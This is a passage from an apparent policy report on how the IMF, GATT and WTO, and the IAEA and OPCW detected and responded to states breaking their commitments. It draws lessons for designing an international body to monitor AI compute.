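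Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95 showed that ordinary reviews could fail too. The managing director brought a retired official, Alan Whittome, back to investigate. Whittome found that Mexico had published figures for its currency reserves only three times a year, and that Mexican officials' confidence had made the Fund's staff less wary. He recommended continuous monitoring of risky countries, faster publication of data, blunter reports and less benefit of the doubt. The board welcomed his recommendations but did little about them until a wider crisis broke out in Asia in 1997. According to the history, countries that didn't need to borrow could also freely ignore the Fund's advice, and often did.

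In June 2007 the board tried to make surveillance stricter. In a new decision, it told members to avoid exchange rate policies that caused instability abroad, whatever their purpose, and listed "fundamental exchange rate misalignment" among the warning signs. This seemed to remove the need to prove intent. China, which had a current account surplus of about 10 per cent of its national output, saw itself as the target and opposed the decision.

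The Fund then struggled to apply the label to any country. Staff disagreed about how to measure misalignment, and a public finding could have moved markets. The board completed no reviews of China between 2006 and 2009, although reviews are normally annual. The global financial crisis gave the Fund more urgent work and made it keener to have China's cooperation. In June 2009 the Fund told staff that they no longer had to use the label.

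The formal power had become stronger, since staff could report a misaligned currency without having to determine the government's intent. But this also made a finding against a powerful country more likely, which made the Fund less willing to issue one. In the hidden-cluster table above, the secretariat has full control of the finding. China's case suggests that even this step is less secure than it looks, because a secretariat has to keep working with the countries it judges.

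### Whether a Fund rule changed behaviour

The Fund's Article VIII has produced better evidence than these individual cases. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. A member can remain under the transitional rules indefinitely, but once it accepts Article VIII it cannot withdraw. The Fund neither rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for staying out.

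Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She controlled for economic growth, trade shocks, reserves, borrowing from the Fund and how recently a country had used restrictions. With these controls, a typical country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69 per cent for a similar country that had accepted it. The difference was greatest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country last had restrictions, and had practically disappeared after six years.

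Simmons thought markets enforced the promise, because governments that broke it risked their reputation with investors. Governments kept it more often when their neighbours did and when their own legal systems were strong. The Fund's loans seemed to play no part in enforcement, since countries borrowing from it were more likely to have restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected a selection effect. The Fund usually urged a country to accept only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent in roughly the four years beforehand.

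Comparing signatories with other governments could mislead. Suppose 50 governments favour open markets and restrict payments in 20 per cent of years, another 50 restrict them in 80 per cent of years, and signing the treaty doesn't change how either group behaves. If 40 of the first group sign and only 10 of the second, signatories will have restrictions in 32 per cent of years and the others in 68 per cent. The treaty will appear to have reduced restrictions by 36 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from which governments signed.

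The actual gap was larger. By von Stein's count, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of yearly observations and other countries in 76 per cent. Simmons's controls had removed much of this gap, but only the part due to things she could measure. Von Stein estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict together, which allowed for unmeasured causes of both, such as a finance minister's belief in free markets. In her model, selection explained between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent effect of signing. Signing made restrictions 13 per cent less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them and made almost no difference after that.

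Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them later. When they reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, the estimates for the first two years rose by only about 4 points. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. They also objected that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable.

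Their own matching study, mentioned earlier, started with 66 signatories and 1,634 possible comparisons, and found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories. They included GATT membership and openness to foreign capital as signs of a government's "political will". In the year after signing, restrictions were 24 points less common among the signatories, but the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points.

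*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) also used matching, and looked at what happened when a government's politics changed. When power moved from right to left, Article VIII had a weaker but still significant effect. This is some evidence that the commitment itself constrained governments, because the new government had different preferences from the one before it, though it may still have shared many of the reasons that led the country to sign.

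The promise probably had some effect for a few years, though nobody has measured it precisely. Expecting as much from a compute charter would be risky. An importer whose bank refuses to supply dollars knows about the restriction at once and can complain, as can the foreign seller, but a secret cluster has no such witnesses.

Von Stein's idea that treaties screen their members might be more useful. A compute body could require applicants to declare their sites and admit inspectors for two years before receiving any benefits. This would discourage governments that did not intend to comply. But countries' compliance with the Fund was best in the year they signed and slipped somewhat afterwards, so inspectors would have to stay just as vigilant after the two years.

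### Why the help came

The postwar record is strong evidence that members kept the system going by doing things the rules did not require. No treaty required Marshall aid or the later swap lines, yet they mattered far more than most of the Fund's formal powers. The Fund's penalties worked poorly against countries that could get money elsewhere, and its lending was effective when the US government wanted it to be.

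Rules still shaped some of this conduct. The European Payments Union obliged creditors to lend, set each country's limit in advance and settled accounts every month. Goodwill alone is unlikely to have produced the same result among 18 governments that were short of gold. In the 1960s central banks spent billions defending par values, the exchange rates that their governments had agreed with the Fund under its treaty. These rates gave the banks a common target. European governments also moved slowly towards the currency convertibility that the treaty called for, although exporters and banks wanted it too.

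The rules are less likely to explain American generosity, because they did not change between 1946 and 1948, while American policy did. In 1946 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 155 for the loan to Britain, which charged 2 per cent interest and required Britain to promise to make sterling convertible. In 1948 it voted 329 to 74 for Marshall aid, which was much larger and mostly a gift. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia a few weeks before, and many members of Congress with little interest in European payments badly wanted to stop the Soviet Union.

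Security also helps explain who later supported the dollar. West Germany, which relied on American troops, promised in 1967 not to exchange its dollars for gold. France had left NATO's military command the year before and had been exchanging its dollars for gold for some time.

The Cold War explains only part of this history. The planners designed the Fund before the Cold War began, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland joined the Payments Union. Countries that feared the Soviet Union still had to work out how to settle a Belgian surplus. The most convincing account is that security gave the United States a reason to help, while well-designed rules, mostly outside the Fund, let Europeans make better use of that help.

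This help passed between allies, which limits its value as a precedent for a compute body. Americans could see a stronger France or West Germany as adding to their own security, but Washington and Beijing have no comparable reason to strengthen each other. The Fund offers almost no evidence of how such a body would work between rivals. The Soviet Union took part at Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreement, and it turned down Marshall aid. Poland left the Fund in 1950, and the Fund expelled Czechoslovakia in 1954.

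## Trade rules: the weak powers of GATT and the strong ones of the WTO

Until 1995, a government that lost an international trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The rules since then have been much stricter, at least on paper. Many of the same governments worked under both sets of rules, so trade allows a more direct comparison of weak and strong formal powers than money does. The weak rules worked better than their text suggests. After more than two decades of working, the stronger system broke down because one member refused to help fill seats on its appeals court.

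### The Havana Charter and its stopgap

The postwar planners wanted a trade organisation alongside the IMF and the World Bank. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter at Havana for an International Trade Organization (ITO). Truman (1949) asked Congress to approve American membership, but the bill stalled. Notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950) record that Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed dropping the bill. Three months later Harold Wilson, the British trade minister, told Parliament that Britain would not ratify the charter either, according to Hansard.

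The classic explanation of US opposition to the charter, which Toye largely accepts in *The International Trade Organization*, is that protectionists disliked its aims while free-trade purists disliked its exceptions. Many of those exceptions had been necessary to reach agreement. Poorer countries, for example, had insisted on being able to protect new industries. The drafters of a compute charter could face the same difficulty, since an exemption that persuades China to join might lose votes in the US Senate.

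The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was supposed to last only until the International Trade Organization (ITO) opened, but the provisional arrangement lasted 47 years. In 1947, 23 countries negotiated tariff cuts at Geneva and wanted rules to stop one another from undoing the cuts by other means. They applied the agreement through a "protocol of provisional application", which let them keep existing laws that conflicted with many of the agreement's rules. President Truman could join without a new vote because Congress had already given presidents the power to trade tariff cuts with other countries.

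American officials were so anxious not to offend Congress that they tried to keep GATT from looking like an organisation. Willoughby's *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation* (1949) explains that the United States insisted on GATT having no secretariat of its own. GATT instead borrowed staff from the commission preparing for the ITO. Willoughby admitted that this was a handicap, because nobody could begin examining a case between meetings. Even so, American officials wrote of "remarkable results" in the US State Department's *Circular telegram* (1950).

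### How GATT disputes worked

Under GATT, a country with a complaint first asked for talks. If these failed, it could ask the members for a panel, usually of three or five trade experts. The panel heard both sides and wrote a report, similar to a court judgment, which had no legal force until the members adopted it. The members decided by consensus, and the accused country took part, so it could block the report, block permission to retaliate and, until a reform in 1989, block the panel itself.

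The United States used this veto in a dispute over tax breaks for its exporters. A panel ruled against the tax breaks, but the United States held up the report for four years and then replaced the law with one that left much of the problem in place.

Keohane noted only one case of retaliation, in 1952. After the United States restricted dairy imports, GATT's members allowed the Netherlands to limit its purchases of American wheat flour to 60,000 tonnes a year, but the Dutch never enforced the limit.

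The overall record was much better than these cases suggest. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, found 207 complaints between 1948 and 1989. Complainants dropped 55, the accused country settled or conceded in 64, and the other 88 led to a ruling. Complainants won 68 of those rulings. Hudec and his colleagues could trace the outcome of 67 of these wins, and in 60 the complainant got all or part of what it was due.

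To estimate how often valid complaints succeeded, researchers included settlements and nine dropped complaints that they judged to be valid, and found a success rate of 88 per cent. But complainants had dropped another 18 cases after making no progress or giving in to pressure, and the records did not show whether those complaints were valid. Counting all 18 as valid complaints that failed gives a lower rate.

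| Period | Success rate for valid complaints | If the other 18 were also valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1979 | 97% | 94% |
| 1980–1989 | 81% | 67% |
| Whole period | 88% | 78% |

Hudec and colleagues thought that the people running GATT in its first years chose only cases they could win. This is another selection effect, so the 97 per cent figure is little evidence of what GATT could have made a determined government do. The team also counted the American tax case as a partial success, which seems generous.

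Even without penalties, a GATT ruling could help the government that lost. A minister who wanted to remove a trade barrier but feared the industry it protected could fight the case, lose and blame GATT. An adverse finding from a compute body might similarly help a government that already wanted to restrain one of its AI companies.

Failures became more common in the 1980s, when governments brought more than half of the complaints and challenged policies that had stronger domestic support. The United States also began imposing illegal trade restrictions to extract concessions from other countries. Hudec and colleagues traced most of these problems to the United States, the European Community and Canada, and suggested that powerful members are the first to resist when a legal system becomes more demanding.

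GATT's largest achievement was lowering tariffs, which hardly involved its panels. In a series of negotiating rounds, governments offered tariff cuts in return for cuts by others, and each cut applied to all members. The average tariff among the main members fell from about 22 per cent in 1947 to less than 5 per cent by the end of the century. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s reduced industrial tariffs by rather more than a third, the Tokyo Round of the 1970s by about a third, and the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, by about 40 per cent. Together, cuts of these sizes reduce tariffs by about three-quarters.

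Governments kept most of their tariff promises partly because their own exporters wanted them to. If a country raised its tariffs again, its exporters risked losing sales abroad and would complain. A limit on AI training runs has no obvious equivalent group of companies to defend it. If a government broke such a limit, few companies at home would lose, and its biggest AI developers might gain.

### Negative consensus in practice

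The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the provisional GATT arrangement in 1995 and ended the losing party's power to block a ruling. Elsig and Eckhardt (2014) call the new dispute system one of the most puzzling developments in international politics in the 1990s, and argue that experience with GATT had given negotiators a better idea of what they were accepting. The United States had wanted a system like this, and Hudec and colleagues noted in 1993 that the draft reforms addressed American complaints that GATT law was too slow and too easy to block.

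Under negative consensus, a report is adopted unless every member, including the government that won the case, agrees to reject it. In return for giving up their veto, governments gained the right to appeal to an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom hear each case.

| Decision | GATT before 1989 | WTO, 1995–2019 | WTO since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel | The accused could block it | The accused could delay it by one meeting | The accused can delay it by one meeting |
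| Adopt the ruling | The loser could block it | Automatic, after any appeal | The loser can block it by appealing |
| Authorise retaliation | The loser could block it | Automatic on request if the loser did not comply | Out of reach if the loser has appealed |
| Appoint appeal judges | No appeals court | Any member could block it | Any member can block it |

Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies went through every stage. Brazil asked for talks in September 2002, arguing that the subsidies encouraged overproduction and pushed down the world price. A panel began work in 2003 and ruled mostly in Brazil's favour in 2004. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings in March 2005, and the ruling took effect later that month.

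The United States repealed one programme in 2006 but kept others. Brazil went back to the WTO, which confirmed in 2008 that the United States had still not complied. Arbitrators then calculated how much trade Brazil could restrict, and in November 2009, seven years after the complaint, the WTO gave Brazil permission to retaliate.

Brazil published a list of about 100 American products that would face higher tariffs and threatened to suspend some American patents and copyrights. In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due to start, the United States offered $147.3 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers. Brazil held off, and for several years the United States subsidised both its own cotton growers and Brazil's. It stopped the payments to Brazil's growers in 2013 and ended the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

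Brazil won permission to retaliate under the automatic rules, but its threat worked because its market was large enough to worry American companies and it was willing to make its own imports more expensive. Antigua won a similar right against the United States over online gambling but never used it.

It is also uncertain how much the new powers improved results. Bown (2004) found that developing countries did better economically from their complaints under the WTO than they had under GATT. But the threat of retaliation influenced the outcomes, and Bown thought it might be premature to credit the stronger legal procedure. The improvement may instead have come from a change in which cases countries brought.

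WTO members had made the rules much easier to enforce than to change. Pauwelyn and Zhang (2018) found in *Busier than Ever* that the number of cases pending before panels and the Appellate Body had reached a peak. But Kahler (2024) points out in *The Bretton Woods Moment* that the WTO had a disappointing record in negotiating new trade agreements, which GATT had done well.

### How the Appellate Body ran out of judges

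The judges served four-year terms, renewable once. The treaty required members to fill vacancies "as they arise" but had no provision for members failing to do so. Appointments still needed an ordinary consensus, so any member could block one.

The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. The body lost two members that summer, one whose term ended and one who resigned. Two more terms expired in December 2017 and September 2018, leaving three judges, the minimum needed to hear a case. Two of those three terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge. A few days earlier, 14 appeals were pending, according to WITA's *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2019). President Biden's administration continued the policy, so no single president was responsible for it.

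The American objections were partly about procedure. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions it did not need to settle, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and treated its own past rulings as precedent. The body did often miss the deadline, partly because of a heavy caseload, and the empty seats made the delays worse.

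The broader complaint was that the judges had invented obligations that governments never accepted. The best-known example is "zeroing", a way of calculating dumping (selling goods abroad for less than at home). Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $90 and one at $110. On average it gives no discount. American officials counted the $10 discount on the first sale but counted the second as a discount of zero, which produced an average discount of $5 and justified an extra duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States argued that the negotiators had left the question open, and that the treaty required judges to accept any permissible reading by national authorities.

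Members can overrule the judges' reading of the treaty by a three-quarters vote, but they never have. This gives the American complaint some force, because a court that nobody corrects in practice may have more power than its founders intended. But many other governments thought the judges were only interpreting vague text, as courts have to.

The United States had a separate complaint about China. When a panel ruled against President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods in September 2020, his administration called the WTO "completely inadequate" for dealing with Chinese practices, according to AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020).

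### Appeals into the void

Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is under way. Because there are no judges to hear the appeal, it never ends, so the report never takes effect and the winner cannot seek permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void".

Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, reports that on 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act that favoured goods made in America, and that the United States appealed. The appeal went to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, notes that the United States was still blocking a proposal to start filling the body's seats, for the 95th time. Other governments have also avoided rulings this way, including Indonesia, which appealed a ruling against its ban on exporting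 nickel ore.

The WTO's legal director had counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many losing governments have chosen not to appeal, so their cases could move on to compliance. Some of them presumably want other countries to accept the rulings they lose, much as governments did under GATT.

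In 2020 a group that included the European Union, China and Brazil set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to send any appeal between them to arbitrators and to accept the result. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines the first two appeals to go to arbitration, over Colombian duties on frozen fries and Turkish rules on medicines. Turkey had made a separate agreement for its case. In two other disputes, over European steel and Costa Rican avocados, the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, but neither side appealed.

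The arrangement restores a binding appeal only between countries that want one. The United States has not joined, and in autumn 2026 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was still urging Indonesia to join, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). She called it a myth that the system does not function. It does still function, but governments use it much less. Members had brought 55 new cases since the breakdown, or about eight a year, compared with about 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years.

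On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the empty seats on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again and referred to 56 examples of overreach it had presented in October. At the same meeting, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. It can block the panel only once, so Brazil can get it by asking again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

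### Whether the strong powers failed

One reading of this history is that the automatic rules were never really automatic, because they depended on members to perform a routine task, and nobody had thought of refusing to do it as a veto. A compute charter might impose a chip ban without a vote once a technical panel confirmed a breach. If members had to agree unanimously on who sat on the panel, any of them could disable the ban by blocking appointments years before a case arose, without having to defend a particular breach.

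Drafters could close that gap quite easily by keeping panel members in office until their successors arrived, or by letting a two-thirds majority appoint new ones. Some lawyers argue that the WTO's general voting rules already allow a majority to fill the seats. The 132 governments make up about four-fifths of the membership, but they have not forced a vote. They may doubt that the United States would obey judges appointed over its objection, and many value their own veto.

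The other reading is that the strong powers worked as their designers wanted for more than two decades, and that the United States refused to fill the seats because the rulings affected policies it cared about. If the court had never ruled against powerful members, it would probably still have its judges. The American objections support this reading. Administrations of both parties complained about the judges, and the best-known complaint concerned zeroing, a method that American officials used themselves.

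Both readings are plausible and compatible. Under GATT, an angry government could block one report without affecting the rest of the system. After 1995 it could still ignore a ruling and accept retaliation, but the judges' interpretation stood and other countries could use it in later cases. The only veto a government still had was over the appointment of judges, and using it damaged every member's right of appeal.

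A compute charter could give members a less destructive way to object, such as letting them suspend one finding for six months while other experts reviewed it. That would work much better for a dispute over how to count FLOP than for a hidden cluster, which could finish a large training run during the suspension. Even with better appointment rules, a powerful member could still resist in other ways. In 2025, for example, the United States also paused its payments to the WTO's budget.

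## Nuclear and chemical inspectors: what happened when members had to act

Two worldwide arms inspectorates are closer to a compute monitoring body than the WTO is, because their inspectors have to find things that a government may be hiding, while WTO panels rule on tariffs and laws that governments publish. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using their nuclear material to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen a ban on chemical weapons since 1997.

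### What inspectors may demand

Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members must declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. IAEA inspectors visit, measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

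If a country's answers don't satisfy the IAEA, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places the country never declared. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can declare that access is "essential and urgent", but inspectors can't force their way in. Countries may also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors information about more places and access to them at short notice.

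The agency's statute requires the Board to report any breach it finds to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical aid and recommend that a member's privileges be suspended. Suspension takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member sits. Only the Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

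The OPCW's powers look stronger. Its members declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop them only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members support it or do not vote. This is a milder form of the WTO's negative consensus.

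### Iraq: declared material and undeclared buildings

Iraq passed its routine nuclear inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site near Baghdad, and checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. Scientists were working on a weapons programme in other buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, acting on American intelligence, a team caught up with lorries carrying away uranium enrichment equipment near Fallujah. The inspectors took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September another team found documents on weapon design, and soldiers surrounded it in a car park for four days because it refused to give up the documents.

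This was mainly a failure of detection. The agency already had the power to request special inspections, but it had no evidence showing which sites to inspect, and American intelligence had also missed much of the programme. The response was unusually strong because Iraq had just lost a war and no permanent member of the Council wanted to protect it.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks. A country under suspicion could reasonably conclude that a report clearing it would not protect it.

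### North Korea: a special inspection refused

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors checked this by analyzing dust wiped from the equipment. Plutonium-241 decays into americium. Chemical separation removes any americium already present, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was separated. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

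American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste and that North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both. The United States allowed the agency to show the photographs to the Board, which backed the request. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, about seven weeks after Blix's request, the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

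The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed them, abstained on even that mild resolution. In the hidden-cluster table's terms, detection and the finding both worked, but inspection failed when North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and the Council would not penalize the refusal.

The United States then negotiated on its own. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal put off the disputed inspection until much of the first power reactor was complete, and the inspection never took place. But the freeze lasted about eight years, monitored by IAEA inspectors. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

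### South Africa and Syria

South Africa's case shows how much inspectors can do when the host country cooperates. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993 and invited inspectors to go anywhere they reasonably asked. To check that no weapons-grade uranium was missing, the inspectors reconstructed years of production from the enrichment plant's operating records and questioned the people who had run it. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

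Satellites could not have provided that assurance. A government would have to open its records in much the same way to prove it had never exceeded a limit on AI training, and if it had something to hide, it could falsely claim to have lost them.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States did not publish its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited once, that June, after Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused to let them return, and the agency never asked for a special inspection. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

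Inspectors might have seen the reactor while it still stood if Israel or the United States had told the IAEA about it. But neither country had much reason to think that telling the agency would stop Syria. This fits the link between detection and action in the deterrence model.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran's case has gone through all six steps more than once. An exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China went along with a series of sanctions over the next four years. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that this shows enforcement depends on what individual governments want, especially the most powerful ones.

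Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, under which Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, limited further enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted much closer inspection. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously violating it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, because the only vote was on whether to continue the relief.

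The United States was the first country to abandon the deal, in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. According to Wasil, the Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspection provisions were weak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

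Good inspection didn't save the Iran nuclear deal. Inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States objected to the deal's terms.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline. The finding was mostly about old activities. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The resolution, printed in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), links three of these places to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that inspectors did not find credible.

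Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. Inspectors planned to visit the site, at Isfahan, the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). But Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

Two IAEA members responded with strikes that the Board had not voted for. Iran has accused the agency of helping the attackers. Grossi, its director general, rejected this in October 2025, and *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) quotes him as saying that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action. Israel had wanted to stop Iran's programme for years, and the one day between the finding and the first strikes was very little time to plan a war. The finding may still have made the attack easier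 to justify.

Iran's law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. Russia had argued in a statement to the Board the day before that nothing in Grossi's latest report amounted to a request for a resolution (Russian Federation, 2025). Iran had left the agreement unused for ten weeks before the vote, which weakens any Russian claim that pressure lost inspectors their best chance of returning.

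### A referral fifteen months late

The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. In June 2025 the Board decided to settle the timing later. It then put off the report again in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, as the United States, Britain, France and Germany recounted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They argued that the Board should finally act because Grossi's staff "have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same."

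The Board voted 23 to 3 for the referral on 9 September 2026, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The delay was partly diplomatic, because many members wanted to give Iran time to change course and talks between Washington and Tehran were continuing. It also shows that members can soften a mandatory step without changing the text. A compute charter could require its board to refer a breach within, say, 30 days, but members could still delay finding that a breach had occurred.

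AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any further pressure. When the Council met on 27 October to hear Grossi, both countries voted against adopting the agenda, but the meeting went ahead because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions.

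In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked the automatic clause in the 2015 deal, and the old UN sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. But carrying out the sanctions still required help from members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of them (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). As with the WTO's appeal judges, the drafters had removed only one veto, in this case the one over restoring sanctions and not the one over monitoring them.

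### What inspectors could see in late 2026

Before the strikes, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Weapons need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. If enriched further, the stock would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to the same article.

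The IAEA can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's June report, says the agency could still use commercial satellite photographs to see vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not tell what they were carrying. A year after Iran declared its new Isfahan plant, inspectors still did not know exactly where it was.

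Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, 13 of which were undamaged in June 2025. During the period covered by the report, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station, which accounts for three of the 13. The fighting that resumed on 28 February 2026 partly explains why they couldn't visit the other ten, but Iran's claim that damaged buildings are too dangerous to enter does not. The Bushehr site itself was attacked in March and April.

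An interim deal between the United States and Iran briefly raised hopes for inspections in June. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By 13 November Grossi was suggesting "incremental steps" instead. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, though this isn't evidence that it had. Six days later, at the Board, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

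Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear programme, replied on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran also argues that wartime inspections would gather intelligence for further attacks, as Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* explains. This argument is convenient for a government that may want to hide its uranium, but it has some basis, because American officials have threatened more strikes and an inspector's report would show what had survived the earlier ones. The IAEA's members had passed resolutions decades earlier stating that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities were illegal, but these did not protect Natanz.

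A compute charter would have the same difficulty. An attacker could use a list of a country's largest data centres to choose targets, so a country that feared attack would have a reason to leave some out even if it were obeying every training limit.

### Where the nuclear cases failed

| Case | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Routine inspectors missed the programme | The Council ordered Iraq to dismantle it after the war |
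| North Korea, 1993 | Samples and satellite photographs exposed a false declaration | No sanctions; the United States negotiated a freeze |
| Syria's reactor | Israel and the United States found it but told inspectors too late | Israel bombed it; the Council did nothing |
| Iran, 2002–2015 | An exile group revealed a plant, and inspectors confirmed it | Sanctions, then a deal |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Inspectors traced old work, then lost sight of the uranium | Two members bombed Iran; the Council took no new action after the referral |

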